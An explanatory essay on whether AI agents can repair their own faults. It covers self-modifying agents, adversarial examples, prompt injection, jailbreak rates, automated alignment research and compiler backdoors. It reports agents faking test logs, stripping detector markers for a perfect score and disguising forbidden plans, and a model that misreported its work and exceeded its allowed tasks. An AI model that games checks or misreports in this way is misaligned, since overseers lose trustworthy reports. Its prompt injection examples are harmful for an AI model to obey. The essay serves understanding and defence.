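A language model needs ordinary code to receive the user's message, load the weights, run the calculation and send back the reply. If that code contained the leaking copying routine, an agent based on the same model could notice that the comparison is missing and add it. The patch would need the same checks as a patch for any other software. The model would answer questions as before, because the patch doesn't change its weights.

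Claude Code's lead developer has it write its own code, presumably including bug fixes, so AI tools already repair themselves in this sense. Running on this code doesn't make it easier or harder for the agent to repair.

The exception is the code that limits what an agent may do or records what it has done. An agent with permission to repair that code can also disable it, as one did in an experiment.

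### An agent that edits its own tools

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs can almost never be found. For example, a new search tool might help or hinder a coding agent, and the only way to find out is to try it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests changes instead of requiring proof that they will help.

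Their system starts with one simple coding agent, which consists of a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and a small Python program that gives the model two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The system then repeats five steps.

1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents, which at first contains only the starting agent. Agents with high scores and few offspring have the best chance, but every agent has some chance.
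2. The parent goes through the logs of its own attempts at programming tasks and proposes one improvement.
3. The parent makes that change to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on 10 tasks. If the agent can still edit code, it gets 50 more, and the best performers get another 140.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

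After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, up from 20.0% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. A human engineer might have made the same changes to the agent. For example, the original editing tool could only overwrite a whole file, and a later version could replace a single passage. Another change made the agent attempt a task several times and pick the best result.

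Keeping the weaker agents was useful, because two ancestors of the best agent had scored lower than their parents. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the starting agent made all the changes. That version's progress soon levelled off, which suggests that the modified agents had become better at modifying agents.

The scores are probably a little too high, because the search picked the winning agent using the same tasks that produced the scores. On Polyglot, the winner solved 38.0% of the 50 tasks used in the search but only 30.7% of the full benchmark. Most of the gain still seems real, because the agent that evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the starting agent's score, and worked well with a newer Claude model. A two-week run cost about $22,000, according to The Decoder.

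The system couldn't change the model's weights, the benchmark or the rules for choosing parents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) lists two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task.

### A perfect score for removing the markers

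Sometimes the agent claimed to have run tests when it hadn't. Sakana AI, one of the organisations behind the project, reports in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the model wrote a fake log in which all the tests passed. Because the log became part of the text it worked from, the model later treated its changes as tested.

Zhang and colleagues asked the system to repair this fault. Their software added markers to the log whenever a tool ran. If the markers turned up in the model's own text, the model had only imitated a tool. An agent could earn up to 2 points for using real tools and not imitating them.

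After 150 rounds, one agent had reached 1.67 points by honest means, such as deleting invented results from the text. Another reached the full 2 points after only two changes. It broke its instructions by removing the markers, so the detector no longer found anything.

The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and they found that such cheating was more common when they left it visible. They caught this case because the archive preserves every change for people to read. A process that selected only for the highest score would have kept the agent that disabled the detector rather than the one that had partly fixed the fault.

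### Why there is no faulty line in the weights

Better tools don't help if the fault is in the weights, and a small invented model shows why these are hard to repair. The model counts the commands c and the links k in a message, and raises an alarm if

0.6c + 0.3k > 1

An attack with one command and one link scores 0.9, so the model misses it. A training step raises both weights by 0.1, and the same attack now scores 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1, so the model blocks it. But the score of a harmless newsletter with three links and no commands also rises, from 0.9 to 1.2, so the model blocks that too.

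Both weights contributed to the wrong answer, but they also contribute to many right ones, so neither alone was the mistake. A programmer could add a line of ordinary code to catch this one attack, but it wouldn't catch a slightly reworded version. A large language model has billions of weights, so nobody can work out all the side effects of a change in advance.

Researchers knew of a striking fault in learned weights well before 2017. By 2013 they had found *adversarial examples*, inputs with tiny changes that make a model give a wrong answer. Training changes the weights to make the error L smaller. An attacker can leave the weights alone and change the picture x to make the error larger:

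x′ = x + ε · sign(∂L/∂x)

This moves every number in the picture up or down by the same small amount ε, whichever direction increases the error. In 2014 Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy applied the formula to a photograph of a panda, which a classifier had recognised with 57.7% confidence. They changed each number by about the smallest step an image file can store. The picture looked the same to a person, but the classifier now labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

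Such small changes are enough because there are so many of them. A picture of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose a classifier multiplies each number by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. If every number moves by 1/255 in a random direction, most of the changes cancel out, and the total typically shifts by about 0.015. If an attacker matches each direction to the sign of the weight, nothing cancels, and the total shifts by

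150,528 × 0.01 / 255 ≈ 5.9

That is nearly 400 times as much. Real classifiers are more complicated, but many behave roughly like this one when the input changes so little. Correcting the answer for the panda photograph would therefore leave the same weakness in place for other photographs.

### Instructions hidden in the data

Language models have a weakness that is easier to exploit, called *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model has to process. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. An applicant hides an instruction in a CV to ignore earlier instructions and approve the candidate, and the model may follow it.

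The author, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. Programmers can prevent that attack completely by sending the database the command and the user's text separately, so that it never treats the text as a command.

A language model receives instructions and data together as one sequence of *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. Developers can label part of the text as data, but the label is just more text. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

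The damage depends on what the model can do. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) demonstrates an attack on an agent that operates a web browser. The attacker sends the user an email with hidden instructions. When the user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent comes across the email and sends the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

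### What serves as a fix

OpenAI's main remedy for prompt injection is retraining the agent. The company trained a second model to invent attacks, try them on a simulated copy of the agent, and improve them by reading the agent's reasoning. It then trains the agent to resist the attacks that worked and deploys the updated model to all users. This cycle of finding and repairing faults is largely automated and can find attacks before criminals do. But OpenAI considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", because attackers will adapt.

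A filter is quicker to install because it doesn't change the model's weights. It checks the input before it reaches the model, or the reply before it reaches the user. David C points out that lists of forbidden phrases work badly because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. Such lists can also block harmless text, such as an article about prompt injection.

Permission limits are meant to reduce the damage from attacks that succeed. One simple rule is that an agent reading a stranger's text should have no more access than the stranger. OpenAI similarly advises users to keep its browser agent logged out of websites it doesn't need for the task. These limits work against attacks nobody has thought of yet, but they also prevent the agent from doing some useful tasks, such as answering email.

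Tests suggest that defences inside the model don't last against a persistent attacker. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used an attacking agent that learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds. The agent made more than 20,000 attacks on nine set-ups in which the model had to keep secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. The one that held was a check in ordinary code, which examined each reply before it reached the user and let no secret through in 15,000 attacks. The task suited this defence, since a program can search for a known secret. It's much harder to write a program that determines whether the user really wanted to send an email.

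Models have improved, however. *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) compared models from 2023 to 2025 on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to make a model do what its developers trained it to refuse. Attacks on the two most resistant models succeeded about 17% of the time on average, which the review calls a qualitative leap. But an attacker can try repeatedly, and if every attempt had an independent 17% chance, the probability of at least one success in ten would be 1 − 0.83¹⁰, or about 84%. This is only a rough guide, because real attempts aren't independent.

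Retraining can also make agents less secure. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large collection of attacks may contain the same one thousands of times, so its size is a poor measure of how much an agent can learn from it.

### Agents that retrain other models

Since 2026, agents have also been designing the retraining. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) presented an agent that reduces faults such as political bias with little human help. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, tested the idea on a larger scale. It covered ten kinds of alignment failure, which is behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers or users want. The version on Anthropic's research blog has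 a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

| Failure | Behaviour that the study tried to reduce |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Carrying out a harmful request in disguise |
| Prompt injection | Following instructions hidden in data |
| Power seeking | Taking covert or harmful action for an unnecessary advantage |
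| Deception | Stating under pressure what the model otherwise treats as false |
| Hallucination | Making claims that the supplied source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape the answer |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information where it's inappropriate |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants |
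| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without the necessary knowledge |

For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results. A monitor, also Opus 4.8, then read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. If the monitor approved, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes, and separate software scored it. All five agents could see the results and build on them.

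The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

If the untrained model scores 0.4 and the trained one 0.7, the method has closed half the gap to 1.0. The overall score was the geometric mean of three to five of these fractions. For fractions of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.57 but the geometric mean is 0.40, and a single zero makes the overall score zero. An agent therefore couldn't succeed by improving only the easiest benchmark. The software also disqualified a method if the model became clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

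The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The best methods also improved results for all ten failures on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to others. This resembles a patch that blocks only the original proof of vulnerability.

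In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. In 60 hours it closed 65% of the gap with about 2,400 examples, while the released version of Opus 4.8 closed 72%. The result is impressive, but Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same automated audit that produced the 65%, and Anthropic's normal training has to deal with far more than ten failures.

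### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety for ideas. Each had up to eight hours, and together they submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

Anthropic doesn't treat this as a direct contest, mainly because the people never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't revise them. The agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure, and because the scores were noisy, the best one is probably partly luck. It was also hard to score well on a first attempt. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities, though a researcher might have fixed that with one more try.

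Anthropic's most striking figures, 85% for the agents and 20% for people on deception, compare the agents' best methods with the average of six human proposals. Claude's method did only 20% better than the best human proposal. A fairer test would give people the same number of attempts, or let the agents submit only their first idea. Since the agents needed hours to beat the best human idea, their first ideas were probably no better than that one.

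The study is better evidence for a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search through many methods, and people refine the promising ones. Anthropic interprets it this way too. The agents cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 for a researcher. Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference to the results.

The monitoring found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. In others, it used training data that imitated the benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the methods reported in the study came from these attempts. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that it caught most of the cheating, because such plans still tend to appear in Opus 4.8's written reasoning. However, Anthropic warns that this might not be true of future models.

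All ten failures already had benchmarks. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that much alignment research consists of vaguer tasks that are hard to check. On these tasks, agents could make systematic errors that neither they nor people notice, and developers would then wrongly believe the next model is safe.

### A fault that stopped a release

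In September 2026, OpenAI had a fault in a much larger model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and no fix ready. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the company had planned to release it in October. In internal tests, the model sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done and went beyond the tasks it was allowed to do. It did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. The Wall Street Journal, which first reported the story, didn't name the evaluations. OpenAI withheld the model, which its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said "didn't quite meet the bar".

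Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that Astra was also less prone to "laziness", or stopping before a task was complete. Jain said it was difficult to balance an agent's ability to push through obstacles with the need to stay within its limits. Training against laziness could have made Astra more likely to ignore those limits, but OpenAI hasn't established this and still plans to investigate the cause of the fault.

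The August study includes deception in its list of failures, but success on a small model with a suitable benchmark doesn't mean a company can quickly repair its most capable model. OpenAI is still working on the underlying model and may succeed. So far, the effective safeguard has been a human decision not to release it.

### What no checker can decide

Even a much better AI could not check every program. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no program can decide, for all possible programs, whether they have a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have that property or none do. His theorem applies to "never reveals the password" because only some programs have that property.

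To see why, suppose somebody had a perfect checker for this property. They could take any program P that has no access to the password and write a new program that does two things.

1. It runs P until P finishes.
2. It prints the password.

The new program reveals the password only if P finishes, so the perfect checker could tell, for every P, whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this, so the perfect checker can't exist. No AI, however capable, can be that checker, because an AI is also a program.

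Rice's theorem still allows proofs about particular programs, such as the corrected copying routine. It also allows checkers that leave difficult cases undecided. Compilers for memory-safe languages do something similar when they reject a harmless program because it breaks their rules. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed a proof that about 8,700 lines of C code, the core of the operating system seL4, behave as specified. Programmers can make such proofs easier by keeping the critical code short.

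The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. An image classifier has a fixed size and accepts pictures of a fixed size, so a computer could in principle test it on every possible picture. At the size used above, there are 256^150,528 possible pictures, which is too many to test in practice. Many faults in language models present a more basic obstacle, because nobody has exactly defined the property to be proved. For example, a proof that a model is never deceptive would first need a mathematical definition of deception.

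### A fault that the source code doesn't show

Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a different problem in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler translates human-readable source code into instructions for the processor. Thompson explained how to change a compiler so that whenever it translated the password-checking program, it secretly made that program accept a second password.

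Anyone who read the compiler's source code would notice this change, so Thompson added a second one that made the compiler insert both changes whenever it translated a new version of itself. He could then delete them from the source code, leaving the source of both programs clean, but every compiler built with the old one still contained both changes.

If a model writes the code, training data and tests for its successor, it could pass on a fault in a similar way, without anyone intending it. In the August study, 74% of the methods used the small model's own output as training material. Chen and colleagues mention that one such technique, consistency training, can reinforce faults a model already has. Someone reading the training program might find nothing wrong with it.

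A system that checks its own work is also likely to miss the same things twice. The chance that a fault gets past both the author and the checker is

P(author misses it) × P(checker misses it, given that the author did)

Suppose the author misses 20% of faults. An independent checker that also misses 20% would let through 4% of all faults, but if it missed exactly the same faults as the author, the full 20% would get through. A second copy of a model checking the first falls somewhere between these cases, because it starts afresh and may have different instructions. For example, the monitor in the August study caught some cheating by agents based on the same model.

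### Proofs and tests from outside

Independent tools can get around Thompson's problem. David A. Wheeler later developed a test that uses a second, unrelated compiler. He translates the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler, then uses the resulting compiler to translate the same source code again. If the suspect compiler is clean, the final output should match, bit for bit, what the suspect compiler produces from that source code. A hidden trick shows up as a difference, unless the second compiler contains the same trick.

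Learned weights don't allow such an exact comparison, because two training runs normally produce different weights even from the same data. But an outside tester can use questions that the model's developers have never seen. The August study did something similar with a hidden benchmark that the agents could not access because the operating system blocked them. The Darwin Gödel Machine's detector was weaker because it relied on markers in code that the agents could edit.

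Proofs can also cover some properties of a learned model. In 2019 Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter showed how to guarantee that small changes to a picture won't alter a classifier's answer. Their method adds random noise to the picture many times and takes the most common answer. If noise with standard deviation σ gives that answer with probability p, where p is more than one half, no change smaller than

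R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's Φ, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squares. In practice the software estimates p from samples, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong.

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is 0.64, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1. Changing all 150,528 values by 1/255 amounts to a change of 1.52. The guarantee holds only for changes smaller than R, so it wouldn't cover a change like the one to the panda.

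It's often more practical to prove something about the ordinary code that controls an agent's permissions than about its weights. Such a proof would hold regardless of how the weights behave or what an attacker writes. If an agent can read email but can't send it, no hidden instruction can make it send a resignation letter. The agent could still give the user a misleading summary of the inbox.
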